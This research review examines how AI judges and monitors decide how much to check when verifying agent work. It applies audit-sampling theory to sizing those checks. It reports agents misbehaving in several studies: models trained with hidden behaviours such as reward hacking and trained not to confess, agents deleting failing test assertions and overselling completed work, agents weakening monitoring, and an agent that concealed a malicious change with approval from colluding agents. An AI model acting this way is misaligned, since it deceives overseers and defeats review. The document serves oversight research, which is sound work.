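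An agent can reasonably answer without good evidence if it already knows the answer. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *LiveBrowseComp* that agents could answer up to 44.5% of the questions in BrowseComp, a benchmark for web research, without tools. Prior knowledge probably explains little of the SeekBench result, because Shao and colleagues removed questions that agents could answer without searching. The trained agents were right 31.6% of the time when they answered with good evidence and 8.4% when they answered without support.

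Reinforcement learning reduced early answers, but the trained agents answered less often at every level of evidence. The share of runs in which they had good evidence but never answered rose from 3.0% to 8.5%. Search-R1, one of the four trained agents, had the fewest early answers (22.6%) and the most failures to answer (18.7%). An error score that combines both problems fell only slightly, from 0.329 to 0.309.

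Liu and colleagues' own study suggests that early stopping also affects newer and stronger models. They asked seven agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, to update software documentation after the code changed or a user reported a gap. This task is more like judging than answering trivia questions is, because the agent has to inspect a repository and decide when it has seen enough. In 33.1% of 1,267 submissions, the agent found related material but stopped before reaching the code or test that settled the matter, and made a plausible assumption instead. In 30.1%, it found one page to edit and didn't look for others that the change affected.

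Liu and colleagues found almost no relationship between a task's difficulty and the agent's effort. The rank correlation was about 0.03, whether they measured effort in tool actions, recorded events or text processed. Agents that stopped investigating early did not necessarily finish early, because they could then spend a long time drafting. A judge could similarly write a long, careful justification after one shallow check.

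### State that agents do not ask for

Agents can also fail to start a check, even when they have a tool for it. In *CivBench* (Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026), language models played the strategy game Civilization VI through 76 tools. A human player sees the map, scores and warnings on the screen, but these agents received almost nothing they had not requested. A rival could therefore come close to winning without any sign of this appearing in the conversation.

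The agents' instructions explained this and advised them to check every player's progress towards victory every 20 turns. They did so only every 30 to 75 turns. Checks on the overall state of the game made up 0.96% to 2.13% of their tool calls, depending on the model, and did not become more frequent towards the end. The agents lost 20 of the 23 games. In all 20, a check at least 20 turns before the end would have revealed the threat, but in 8 the agent made no such check in the last 20 turns.

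Some of these agents had planned to look. Andrews and colleagues checked whether the agents carried out 142 commitments from their written plans within ten turns. The agents scored 58%, with half credit for partial completion. "Check victory progress" was among the commitments they failed to keep. This resembles the gap in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* between what agents conclude and what they do, although an agent may also have good reasons to change its plan.

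The study is a pilot with only 23 games, and it doesn't show that more checking would have prevented any defeat. An agent may learn that a rival is winning and still be unable to stop it. But the results suggest that a general instruction to inspect the files may not be enough to make a judge open the diff if the transcript doesn't mention the deleted assertions.

### Do over-searching and early stopping have the same cause?

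An agent whose decision to stop depends little on the evidence would search too long when a source contained nothing useful, and stop too soon when one more step would have found the decisive evidence.

Individual models do behave this way. On the source that always failed, Qwen2.5-7B answered 156 of 300 questions, typically on its second action. But after judging five results in a row useless, it answered in only 3 of 122 cases. Search-R1 answered 27% of the questions on that source after one or two searches and used its whole budget on 45%. Changing the setup can also turn one error into the other. Turning on reasoning mode raised the share of questions Qwen3-32B answered on the failing source from 11% to 97%. But when the source recovered after two failures, the model answered 47% of questions before seeing any real result, and its Δ was close to zero.

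Another explanation, close to Simon's satisficing, is that agents do respond to evidence but stop at the first thing that looks like an answer. Searches would then run longer when nothing plausible turns up. The agents in SeekBench answered more often when the evidence was better. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) found that when agents disagreed on a question, the correct ones had made 14 fewer searches on average while finding far more of the needed evidence. A long search may therefore result from not finding anything. This explanation fits the documentation agents well, but it can't explain why agents answer after seeing only irrelevant paragraphs.

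The two errors could also arise at different points. Agents that kept searching had usually judged the results correctly but failed to act on that judgment. Agents that stopped early may have wrongly believed that they had enough. It is much harder to notice that a good explanation of some code lacks one important exception than to see that a paragraph about the wrong subject is useless. SeekBench can't show whether this happened, because another model, not the agents, rated whether the evidence was sufficient.

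To test directly whether early stopping and over-searching have the same cause, researchers could copy the conversation just before the agent answers, ask the agent in the copy whether its evidence is sufficient, and then discard the copy. If agents often say no but answer anyway, the cause is the same. If they mostly say yes and are wrong, the causes differ, and a harness that acts on their judgments would not prevent early stops.

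Researchers could also measure unnecessary and missed searches in the same models. *Search Wisely* (2025) counts a search as unnecessary if the agent would have given an equivalent answer without it, and as missed if a step without a search leads to a wrong answer. These definitions are rough, since a search can be worth making even if it doesn't change the answer, and a wrong answer may come from bad reasoning. But if models like Sonnet 5, whose decision to stop when a source fails depends partly on the evidence, still answer too early as often as other models, the two errors probably have separate causes.

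A shared cause is plausible for the small open models, where the same agent makes both errors on the same source. For stronger models, the documentation study suggests that mistaken beliefs about how much evidence is enough are a more likely cause. Those beliefs are probably the greater danger for a judge whose tools work. A properly converted test file is relevant and supports a pass, so the judge has no reason to call it useless. After opening several such files, the judge may think it has seen enough, even though it hasn't opened the faulty one.

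## Why do judges with the same tools check different amounts?

Two judges with the same tools can check very different amounts. The difference may come from the model, its instructions, how easy the tools are to use well, the length of the case, how finished the agent's report looks, or how confident the judge is in an answer before checking. Researchers have tested some of these causes in experiments, but others are supported only by observational evidence or a plausible argument.

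### The model

The most detailed counts come from the experiment in which Brown and colleagues gave four judges a false note about the correct verdict. The judges had the same tools and chose how many turns to take. A turn is one response from the model and can contain several tool calls. The table gives the share of runs in each range of turns.

| Judge | 1–3 turns | 4–6 | 7–10 | 11–15 | 16 or more |
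|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 13% | 28% | 28% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10% | 25% | 32% | 20% | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B | 16% | 25% | 14% | 11% | 34% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 29% | 10% | 15% | 18% | 28% |

The median was between 7 and 10 turns for every judge except Sonnet, but some judges varied more from run to run than others. Opus took a moderate number of turns in most runs. GPT-OSS gave its verdict within three turns in 29% of runs and took at least 16 in 28%. It may have adapted to the case or stopped more or less at random, but the turn counts aren't enough to tell which.

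This evidence is observational. Every run included the false note, which may have changed some judges' effort more than others'. The counts also cover only cases that each judge had got right without the note, so the four sets of cases differ slightly. More turns didn't clearly mean better verdicts, either. Without the note, each judge was right on 70.5% to 76.3% of cases. With it, the Claude judges gave up correct verdicts more often in runs with more turns, while the other two did so less often. The extra turns didn't necessarily make the Claude judges easier to sway, because hard cases may both take more turns and leave more room for doubt.

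*CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a fair comparison. In it, three models reviewed the same 465 pull requests (proposed code changes) with the same tools, prompts and harness. The harness cut off reviews that got stuck, which happened on 103 pull requests with Qwen3.6 and on none with DeepSeek V4 Flash or Claude Sonnet 5. But the models differed in how their providers ran them, and the researchers declined to compare their total use of text. They published the number of tool calls in every run, so others could compare how much the models checked on the same pull requests.

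The number of tool calls can vary widely between models, even on the same question. On one question in *Legal Research Bench* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, Gemini 3.1 Pro made 19 calls and Kimi K2.6 made 174. The five models with full marks made between 37 and 45. Kimi met every criterion in the marking scheme but failed the check on its sources because it cited no legal authority.

A single run per model can't show how much of such a gap is luck. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues point out that one different tool call can change the rest of a run, even at the setting meant to remove randomness from the model's choices.

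No published experiment appears to compare how many checks different judge models make on identical cases, with repeated runs and everything else held constant. We don't know how much of the variation comes from the models themselves, whether a model that checks a lot on code also does so on web research, or whether the models that check more do so on the cases that need it. Training is a likely source of differences, because rewarding only correct verdicts may teach different habits than a reward that also penalizes tool calls. Raising a model's reasoning effort did not reliably improve scores in AJ-Bench, so it is not an obvious remedy.

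### Instructions and the harness

Experiments show that instructions affect how much an agent checks, though often not in the intended way. Many search agents that were told their budget waited for the deadline, and the Civilization agents checked on their rivals less often than their instructions advised.

The wording of an instruction can also change what a judge reports finding. Brown and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a list of seven or nine kinds of fault and asked which ones were present in a failed run. They then added a note to the instruction. When versions of the note stated that the run contained these faults, the judge reported 46% to 65% of the kinds it had not reported without the note. When other versions only asked it to verify whether the faults were there, the figure was 22% to 24%. This experiment measured verdicts, not checks, but it suggests that developers should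 ask a judge to look for a fault without telling it that the fault exists.

Some differences that look like a model's choice come from the harness. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes VerifiAgent, which chooses its checks by fixed rules, and OpenReward and TALE, which check only when the evidence seems weak. The same model would probably check different amounts in each. The harness can also limit checking. On two of their five sets of tasks, Brown and colleagues had the harness send judges an instruction to stop after 40 calls, because some judges had kept rechecking claims they could not resolve.

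### Tools that are hard to use well

A judge may fail to find a fault even when it has a tool that could reveal it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap with an investigator agent, whose task resembles a judge's because it must find what is wrong with another AI system.

The researchers trained copies of a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or writing code that passes particular tests without solving the problem. They instilled each behaviour using either sample conversations or documents that described it. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess, which made 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

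The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, was not told which behaviour to look for. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. The harness kept it working until it had written 25,000 tokens (the pieces of words that language models process), and then it made ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

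Three of the tools change how the investigator gets text from the model. Text completion has the model continue raw text outside the usual chat format, where it may reveal things it hides in conversation. Prefilling forces the model's answer to start with chosen words. User sampling has the model write the user's next message. Each tool also came in a "scaffolded" version, in which a second AI model writes many varied inputs, runs them all and returns the results.

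| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, prefilling or user sampling | 34.5–35.0% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Summaries of earlier test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The plain tools didn't help, although the same techniques can reveal a lot when they are scaffolded. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations for it.

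One reason is that agents underuse good tools. The investigator never called text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. It also used tools badly. With prefilling, it often made the model start with words that the model would probably have written anyway. If the plain text-completion tool had helped as much as the scaffolded version, using it in a third of runs should have raised success to about 43%, assuming those runs were typical. Success didn't rise, so the investigator must also have used this tool poorly when it did call it.

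A tool can also draw the investigator away from better checks. The summaries came from Petri, an automated auditing program that had already held test conversations with each model. When the investigator read them, it asked the model only about a third as many questions as it did without them. In half of these runs, it used its questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which was not one of the 14 behaviours. The investigator found a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs with chat alone, but in 37 with the summaries. The summaries did help with some behaviours, such as excessive deference to users, which the investigator detected in 41 runs, up from 17.

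Honesty steering, a tool that alters the model's internal activity to make its answers more honest, was worse. The altered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the investigator then put its effort into false leads.

Finally, the investigator sometimes had good evidence but failed to form the right hypothesis. For the model that cheats on tests, a tool that reads internal activity showed features related to the format of programming-contest problems. The investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code, but never tried the specific situation in which the model would cheat. Another model grew more excited as a conversation went on. The summaries described this directly, but the investigator mistook it for flattery.

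The success rates come from an experiment in which the researchers gave the same investigator different tools for the same models. The explanations are less certain, since they rest mostly on what the investigator did in runs where nobody controlled its choices. The scaffolded tools also test many more inputs per call and use a second model, so ease of use may not be their only advantage. Results also varied by target, and no tool raised success by more than 2.1 points on the models hardest to audit. Stronger investigators may need less help than Haiku 4.5 did.

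The harness didn't let the investigator stop early, so the experiment covers how it chose checks but not how it would decide when to stop. A judge that can stop at any time may do worse with an awkward tool. In the test-conversion example, a judge whose tool opens one file at a time has to decide which of the 40 files to read and when to stop. It wouldn't have to make either decision if the tool listed every removed assertion.

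### Long cases

A judge's effort may not grow in proportion to the length of the case. In the code-review study, token use was 25% to 51% higher for changes with twice as many lines, depending on the model, so the reviewers used fewer tokens per changed line on large changes. This doesn't prove that they read large changes less carefully, because every review has some fixed overhead and the totals include an agent that fixed the faults afterwards. The evidence is also observational, and large changes differ from small ones in ways other than length.

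The length of the surrounding files mattered too. The researchers scored the code on how easy it was to maintain, and reviewers took more turns on low-scoring code but wrote no more comments. Once the researchers accounted for file size, the score no longer clearly predicted the amount of text used. The typical low-scoring change involved files of 2,146 lines, compared with 128 for high-scoring ones, and the reading tool returned at most 500 lines per call. Reading a long file in full therefore took five calls instead of one, so a high number of calls can result from long files alone.

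METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a much more extreme case. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research had six days to study about 1,300 transcripts of OpenAI agents involved in a security incident. Many were millions of tokens long. In *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, Albergotti (2026) estimates that the transcripts together contained as much text as 10,000 novels.

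The investigators could not read this much themselves, so they gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed other agents. The work used about $400,000 of computing credits. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A search of all the transcripts for signs of tampering missed several cases the investigators knew about.

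Human spot checks caught some errors but were difficult to do. Short extracts made little sense out of context, and the agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which often didn't highlight the most important findings. Better prompts helped somewhat. METR believes a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, although no human team could have done the work in six days.

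This account shows that AI agents can be unreliable when they read long transcripts, but it doesn't show how much the length contributed. The investigators did not compare long transcripts with short ones or measure how much of each transcript the agents read. Some errors may have come from skipping evidence and others from misunderstanding it.

### Reports that look finished

A judge may check less when a report is confident and tidy, because there seems to be little left to check. No published experiment seems to have varied how finished a report looks and counted the judge's checks.

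The best evidence comes from the same investigation. According to METR, its GPT-5.6 Sol agents often accepted the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing without questioning it. In one case, an agent had described a malicious code change as harmless, and the GPT-5.6 Sol agent that summarised the transcript didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the first may have made the conduct sound too serious, partly because the agent under review had obtained approval, which had come from other agents taking part in the same activity.

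A transcript contains the agent's reasons for each step, and a judge that reads thousands of them may come to treat them as facts. METR worried that this had made its own view of the agents too charitable. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation, and the investigators could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them, although they noticed no case of this. Their evidence is observational and concerns how the judges interpreted what they read. It does not show that the judges read less as a result.

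Signs of success in a transcript may have a similar effect. On four of Brown and colleagues' five sets of tasks, the false note reversed a larger share of correct passes than of correct flags. On the fifth, a set of software repairs, it turned 36% of correct flags into passes and 21% of correct passes into flags. The transcripts in this set included tests that the agent had run successfully, which the researchers suspect made bad work easier to defend. They also suggest that the judges may have seen this well-known benchmark in training.

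### Judges that think they already know

Telling a judge the verdict in advance can make it check less. In an experiment, Brown and colleagues ran the same judge on the same case with and without a note giving the verdict. In one case, an agent was supposed to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees but instead made its own tables with 12 rows. In both runs, the judge began with the same steps and saw the real tables in a listing. Without the note, it made 30 calls, counted the rows in the real tables and rated the work 25% complete. With a note that the work was complete, it stopped after 11 calls without opening the real tables and rated the work 95% complete.

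Only a minority of the harmful reversals followed this pattern. An ensemble of AI models classified 23% of them this way overall, and 11% for the Claude judges. Three people who labelled 97 of the reversals put the figure at 18%. The note could also improve checking. In about a third of the cases where the note corrected a wrong verdict, the judge had made a decisive new check.

One of those cases also shows a judge relying on an assumption. An agent claimed that a film was on a director's published list of favourites, but the website blocked the judge from opening the list. Without a note saying that the work was incomplete, the judge made 40 calls, couldn't find the list and accepted the claim, partly because the film was well known. With the note, it also made 40 calls, but one of them opened an archived copy of the list, which didn't include the film. A count of calls would show no difference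 between the two runs.

A judge can also be wrong about what a check can settle. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, asked four models to sort criteria into those that a fixed procedure can settle, such as whether a company keeps its logs for 24 months, and those that need judgment, such as whether a disclosure is adequate. The models agreed almost perfectly on clear examples.

The models did much worse on 73 criteria from the rules of a working credit agent. Of the 24 that needed judgment, GPT-4o wrongly classified 17 as ones a fixed check could settle. Claude Sonnet made the same mistake on 15, Llama 3.1 on 11 and Claude Opus on 7. A newer reasoning model got 22 wrong. All four of the original models misclassified the same 7, so agreement between models was only a partial safeguard.

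Some rules seem easier to check mechanically than they are. One forbids the agent to record a customer's consent unless the customer has explicitly given it. A simple check could read the "customer_consent_logged" field, but the agent fills in that field itself, so the check would rely only on the agent's own account. A judge makes a similar mistake if it treats passing tests as proof of a good conversion when the agent has deleted the assertions.

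The errors sometimes went the other way. On 231 criteria from the EU's AI Act and US financial guidance, GPT-4o almost never called a criterion checkable when it needed judgment, but it missed 74% of the criteria that a fixed check could settle. A developer therefore can't choose one model as the cautious option for every set of rules.

The exact rates are uncertain. The 73 criteria come from one agent, and with only 24 judgment criteria, the error intervals span about 35 percentage points. The rule-makers had also marked 20 of those 24 as needing both a fixed check and judgment. If these count as checkable, only four judgment criteria remain, of which GPT-4o misclassified three and Opus one. For the legal texts, most of the reference answers came from an AI model. Rhodes measured how models label criteria, not how they investigate cases. A judge may plausibly stop after one simple check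 if it wrongly treats that check as sufficient, but the study did not test this.

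## What can audit sampling tell a monitor about how much to check?

Financial auditors have a problem much like an AI judge's, because they have to give a verdict on a large company's accounts as a whole but can check only a fraction of its transactions. Auditing standards therefore link the amount of checking to the risk of error, and auditors can use statistical formulas to calculate how many items to check for a given risk. These methods were developed for accounts, so applying them to AI monitors is reasoning by analogy. Auditors often check less than they should, and researchers have studied why.

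### The audit risk model

In PCAOB's *AS 1101*, audit risk is the risk that an auditor gives the wrong opinion on accounts that are materially misstated, meaning wrong by enough to matter to the people who rely on them. The PCAOB, or Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, regulates the auditors of US public companies. Auditors usually write the model as:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

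Inherent risk is the chance that an account contains a material misstatement, before considering the company's safeguards. Control risk is the chance that those safeguards, such as a second signature on large payments, fail to prevent or catch it. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's procedures then miss it.

The auditor can assess the first two risks but has direct control only over detection risk. A target for audit risk therefore determines how much detection risk is acceptable:

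detection risk = audit risk / (inherent risk × control risk)

PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the standard on audit sampling, splits detection risk into the chance that broad comparisons, such as this year's sales against last year's, miss a misstatement and the chance that detailed tests of individual items miss it. Suppose the auditor accepts an audit risk of 5%, sets inherent risk at 100%, and expects the company's controls to miss half of all material misstatements and the broad comparisons to miss 30% of those that remain. Detailed tests may then miss up to 0.05 / (1 × 0.5 × 0.3), or a third, of the misstatements still left. If the controls and comparisons caught nothing, detailed tests could miss only 5%.

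For a monitor, inherent risk is the chance that the agent's work is bad, and control risk is the chance that other safeguards, such as the project's automated tests, let bad work through. Suppose 20% of test conversions are bad, the automated tests let half of those through, and the developer accepts a 1% chance that a conversion is bad and gets past everything. Detection risk can then be at most 0.01 / (0.2 × 0.5), or 10%. Out of 1,000 conversions, 200 are bad, the tests stop 100 of them, and the monitor has to catch at least 90 of the other 100.

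The 1% target should come from outside the model, by weighing the harm a miss would cause against the resources checking takes, as in a value-of-information calculation. The PCAOB justifies accepting some uncertainty in the same way.

The inputs are also rough. *International Standard on Auditing 200*, from the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), makes the mathematical version optional and describes risk assessment as a matter of professional judgment rather than precise measurement. The general approach remains current. In August 2026, the board that sets the international standards proposed revising its rules on audit evidence and responses to risk while keeping a risk-based framework (IAASB, 2026).

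The model sets no limit on false alarms, but a monitor also needs one. IFAC calls the risk of wrongly declaring accounts misstated "ordinarily insignificant". The PCAOB says that an auditor who wrongly suspects a misstatement would normally do more work and discover the mistake. A monitor's flag may halt an agent immediately, without further work that would reveal a false alarm.

### Are the risks independent?

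Critics argue that multiplying the risks treats them as independent when they are often related. Journal of Accountancy's *Research Summary 1* (2000) gives the example of two firms with identical controls, one of which is inherently riskier. An auditor who looks only at the controls will assign both firms the same control risk. But the riskier firm has more material misstatements to catch, so the same controls are more likely to fail there.

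Messier and Austen (2000), in *Research Summary 2*, had 124 senior auditors and managers assess eight cases that differed in their inherent risk factors and in the results of control tests. The auditors' assessments of inherent risk and control risk were positively correlated, which Messier and Austen take as evidence that auditors recognise that the two are connected. The correlation doesn't show that auditors adjust by the right amount.

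The multiplication is valid if each risk is conditional on the ones before it. Control risk then has to be the share of *bad* conversions that the tests miss. Suppose half of all conversions are easy and half are hard. Of the easy ones, 2% are bad, and the tests miss 20% of those. Of the hard ones, 38% are bad, and the tests miss 80% of those. A developer who averages the two kinds will calculate an inherent risk of 20% and a control risk of 50%, and so expect 10% of conversions to be bad and get past the tests. The actual figure is 15.4%, because nearly all the bad conversions are hard ones, which makes the control risk 77%.

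A monitor with a detection risk of 10% would then leave an audit risk of 1.5% instead of the intended 1%. If the monitor also misses more bad conversions when they are hard (15%) than when they are easy (5%), audit risk rises to 2.3%. Such dependence is plausible for AI systems, since a task that is hard for the agent may also be hard for a judge built from a similar model.

### How many items to check

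A simple formula gives the number of randomly chosen items needed to find at least one fault. Let p be the share of items that are faulty. One random item is sound with probability 1 − p, and n of them are all sound with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, if the collection is large. If β is the chance of missing every fault that the auditor accepts, then:

(1 − p)ⁿ = β

n = ln(β) / ln(1 − p)

With β = 5% and p = 5%, this gives −2.996 / −0.0513 = 58.4, so the auditor needs 59 items. In a PCAOB example, if an auditor finds no deviations from a required procedure in 60 items, the risk that the true deviation rate exceeds 5% may be acceptably low.

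| Share of items that are faulty | Items needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |

At this level of confidence, the sample size n is about 3 divided by p. The auditor has to choose p, the smallest share of faults that the sample should reliably reveal, which auditors call the tolerable rate. Finding no faults in 59 items doesn't mean there are none, because a sample of that size would contain no faults 55% of the time even if 1% of all items were faulty.

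Together, the risk model and the formula show how much to check to meet a target audit risk. Suppose a very large test conversion counts as bad if at least 5% of its files are faulty. The base rate is again 20%, and the developer accepts an audit risk of 1%.

| Share of bad conversions that the tests let through | Acceptable detection risk | Files to check |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 59 |
| 50% | 10% | 45 |
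| 25% | 20% | 32 |
| 10% | 50% | 14 |

If the tests let through only 5% of bad conversions, the developer already has the 1% target without any checks by the monitor.

These numbers hold only if the judge recognises every fault it sees. Auditors call the risk of errors unrelated to sampling, such as misreading a document or using the wrong procedure, nonsampling risk. The PCAOB assumes in its risk model that good planning and supervision make this risk negligible. That assumption is unsafe for AI judges, given how often one judge in AJ-Bench misread its tool output.

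If a judge recognises each faulty item it checks with probability d, independently each time, pd replaces p in the formula. With d = 80% and p = 5%, the judge must check 74 items instead of 59. But its errors may not be independent. If every faulty item has the same kind of fault and the judge can't recognise that kind, checking more items won't help.

The judge also has to sample from the right collection. The PCAOB notes that an auditor can't find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. To find goods that a company shipped but never recorded as sales, the auditor should start from shipping documents. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study by the AI research organisation Transluce, describes a coding agent whose report had a similar gap. The agent reported that it had converted the integration tests, including 16 in one file, but it had deleted another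 test in that file after failing to convert it. A judge could check all 16 and find nothing wrong. To find the deleted test, it would need to start from the list of tests that existed before the agent began.

### Ways to choose the sample

The formula above is for attribute sampling, where each item either has a certain feature or doesn't. An auditor might check whether each payment has the required approval, and a judge might check whether each converted test still has its assertions. If the evidence for an item is missing and no suitable alternative procedure is available, the PCAOB says that auditors doing attribute tests should ordinarily count the item as a deviation. A judge that instead replaces an unverifiable claim with one that is easier to check will make the work look better than it is.

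In stratified sampling, the auditor divides the items into groups and samples each group separately. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022), the Irish edition of the international sampling standard, gives the example of an account where 20% of the items make up 90% of the value. The auditor can check more of the large items, but those results don't apply to the small ones, which need their own sample or some other evidence. Grouping similar items can also reduce the total number of checks needed.

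Monetary-unit sampling selects individual dollars rather than whole transactions. For an account worth $1 million, the auditor might start at a random point and select every 20,000th dollar, then examine the transactions containing the 50 selected dollars. A $100,000 invoice is certain to be among them, while a $1,000 invoice has a 5% chance. The method suits auditors looking for overstated amounts, since overstating a transaction makes it more likely to be selected.

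A judge could similarly select every 80th changed line in a diff and check the files that contain those lines. This would favour files with many changes, so a file whose only changes are four deleted assertions would have only a 5% chance of selection. It would work better to weight files by how much harm a fault in them could do. The weights should not come from the agent's own account of which changes matter, because the agent could then steer the judge away from a fault.

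Sequential sampling, as in Wald's test, lets the results determine how many items to check, but the auditor has to fix the rule in advance. Suppose an auditor accepts a process if a sample of 59 items contains no faults. If it contains exactly one, the auditor extends the sample to 93 items and accepts if there are no more faults. Either sample size on its own would keep the risk of accepting a process with a 5% fault rate below 5%. But together they give that process two chances to pass, and it passes 7.5% of the time. Starting with 70 items and extending to 100 after a single fault would keep the risk just below 5%.

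### Sampling within one transcript

Suppose an agent's transcript has 400 steps and 12 of them are bad. A judge can usually read the whole transcript, so "checking a step" here means comparing it with outside evidence, such as the file it changed. If the judge checks 59 steps at random, it misses all 12 bad ones about 14% of the time. Checking 59 steps was enough for a fault rate of 5%, but the rate here is 3%.

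The judge has to check 88 steps to lower the chance of missing all 12 bad steps to 5%. The formula gives 99, slightly too many, because it doesn't account for the number of remaining steps shrinking as the judge rules out sound ones. This correction matters only for small collections. In a transcript ten times as long with the same share of bad steps, the judge would have to check 98.

| Bad steps among 400 | Chance that 59 random checks miss them all | Checks needed for a 5% chance of missing them all |
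|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.1% | 28 |
| 12 | 14% | 88 |
| 3 | 62% | 253 |
| 1 | 85% | 380 |

If only one of the 400 steps is bad, the judge has to check 380 of them to have a 95% chance of finding it, since that chance equals the share it checks. In the conversion with 40 test files, one of them faulty, it would have to open 38. Random sampling therefore works well for faults spread throughout a case but badly for isolated ones.

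Isolated faults need directed checks, which cover the places where a fault is most likely or would do the most harm. The PCAOB tells auditors to examine every item for which they can't justify accepting sampling risk, including any that could contain a material misstatement on its own. Those items don't count as part of the sample. For a monitor, the equivalent items might be steps that delete files, change permissions or merge code. A simple program can often list these steps, so the judge doesn't have to search for them.

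Suppose 15 of the 400 steps are of this kind, and there is an 80% chance that the single bad step is one of them. A judge that checks all 15 and 44 random steps from the rest finds the bad step 82% of the time, while a judge that checks 59 random steps finds it 15% of the time. The benefit depends on the first judge knowing where to look, because if the bad step is among the other 385, that judge finds it only 11% of the time.

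Stratification also helps with faults that are spread out. If all 12 bad steps are among the 100 that changed something, the judge needs to check only 21 of those 100 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. But a judge that samples only from those 100 would miss any misconduct in the other 300 steps, such as reading a password file without permission.

Faults in a transcript may also occur close together, and a judge that samples whole passages is then more likely to miss them all. Suppose the judge divides the 400 steps into 20 passages of 20 and checks three passages at random, or 60 steps. If all 12 bad steps are in one passage, the judge misses them 85% of the time, compared with about 14% if it chooses 60 steps separately. Separate steps can be hard to understand out of context, however, as METR's investigators found. The judge can also read the text around each step, but this takes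 more effort.

When a judge finds a fault, it can use that fault to decide what to check next. IAASA suggests that auditors look for features that the faults in a sample share, such as a location or type of transaction, and then examine everything with that feature. Similarly, a judge that finds deleted assertions in one file could search the whole diff for more deleted assertions. IAASA also warns that such faults may be intentional. If an agent deleted the assertions to hide failing tests, its other claims deserve less trust.

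### Sampling across transcripts

A developer with thousands of transcripts may want to know how often agents misbehave or to catch every serious case, and these goals require very different amounts of checking. Transluce's study, which used an AI judge to measure two behaviours in about 8,600 real coding sessions, shows the difference.

The first behaviour was overselling, where an agent makes its work seem more complete or certain than it is. The other was monitor evasion, where it weakens monitoring or review without the user's permission. The researchers gave the model Claude Fable an informal description of each behaviour and annotated transcripts. It drafted a detailed rubric, which they reviewed and rewrote where needed. For each session, the judge decided whether the behaviour was present, whether the decision was a close call, and whether the case was severe. A case was severe if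 it was flagrant (blatant and persistent, or showing malicious intent) or had significant consequences, such as unreviewed code going directly to users.

Zhang summarises the results as severe cases of each behaviour in around 2% of sessions, but those rates come from only one of the study's two collections. The table gives the rates and the number of sessions for each.

| Collection | Severe monitor evasion | Severe overselling |
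|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat, a public dataset | 1.9% of 4,990 | 1.8% of 4,788 |
| Transluce's own sessions | 0.0% of 3,671 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

With both collections combined, each rate is about 1.1%, but that figure isn't very useful because the rates differ so much between them. A developer whose users resemble those in SWE-chat should expect a rate closer to 2%, while one whose users resemble Transluce's staff should expect almost none. The study also can't show which models misbehave most, because each model handled a different, non-random set of sessions.

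About 95 sessions in the public collection (1.9%) contain severe monitor evasion. A judge that read about 155 random sessions would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. If it read 1,000, it could typically estimate the rate to within about 0.8 percentage points, but it would leave about 76 of the 95 bad sessions unread. To catch all of them, the judge has to examine every session or have a reliable way to tell which ones it can skip.

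The estimates also depend on the judge's accuracy. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of clean sessions as severe, there would be about 49 false alarms, roughly half of the 95 flags. The researchers designed their procedure to avoid false alarms in severe cases, so the real number may be much lower. The judge would also miss misconduct that left no sign in the transcript. A larger sample doesn't correct either kind of error, and error bars that cover only sampling error don't include them.

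### Why some selection should stay random

Developers will usually want to direct most checks at the sessions that look riskiest. But if they check only those, they can't estimate how much bad conduct they miss. Suppose a low-compute filter marks 500 of 5,000 sessions as suspicious, and the judge finds 60 bad ones among them. The developer doesn't know whether the other 4,500 sessions contain no bad cases or hundreds.

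A small random sample can answer this roughly. If the judge also checks 225 of the 4,500 unmarked sessions and finds two bad ones, the developer can multiply by 20 and estimate that there are 40 in total. Auditors estimate errors in accounts the same way. In the PCAOB's example, an auditor who checks every twentieth item and finds a total of $3,000 in overstatements estimates $60,000 for the whole account. An estimate based on two bad sessions is very uncertain, and the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 140. But the developer learns that the filter probably misses some cases, and can examine the two bad sessions to see what it missed.

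Random selection also makes checks harder to anticipate. The American Accounting Association's *The Impact of Account-Level Inspection Risk on Audit Program Planning Decisions* describes an experiment in which 182 experienced auditors planned how many hours to spend on different accounts. They planned about seven more hours for trade receivables when regulators were likely to inspect that account than when they were unlikely to, even though the risk of misstatement was the same. They also moved hours away from accounts with a higher risk of misstatement but a lower risk of inspection. The summary suggests that regulators could use more random inspections.

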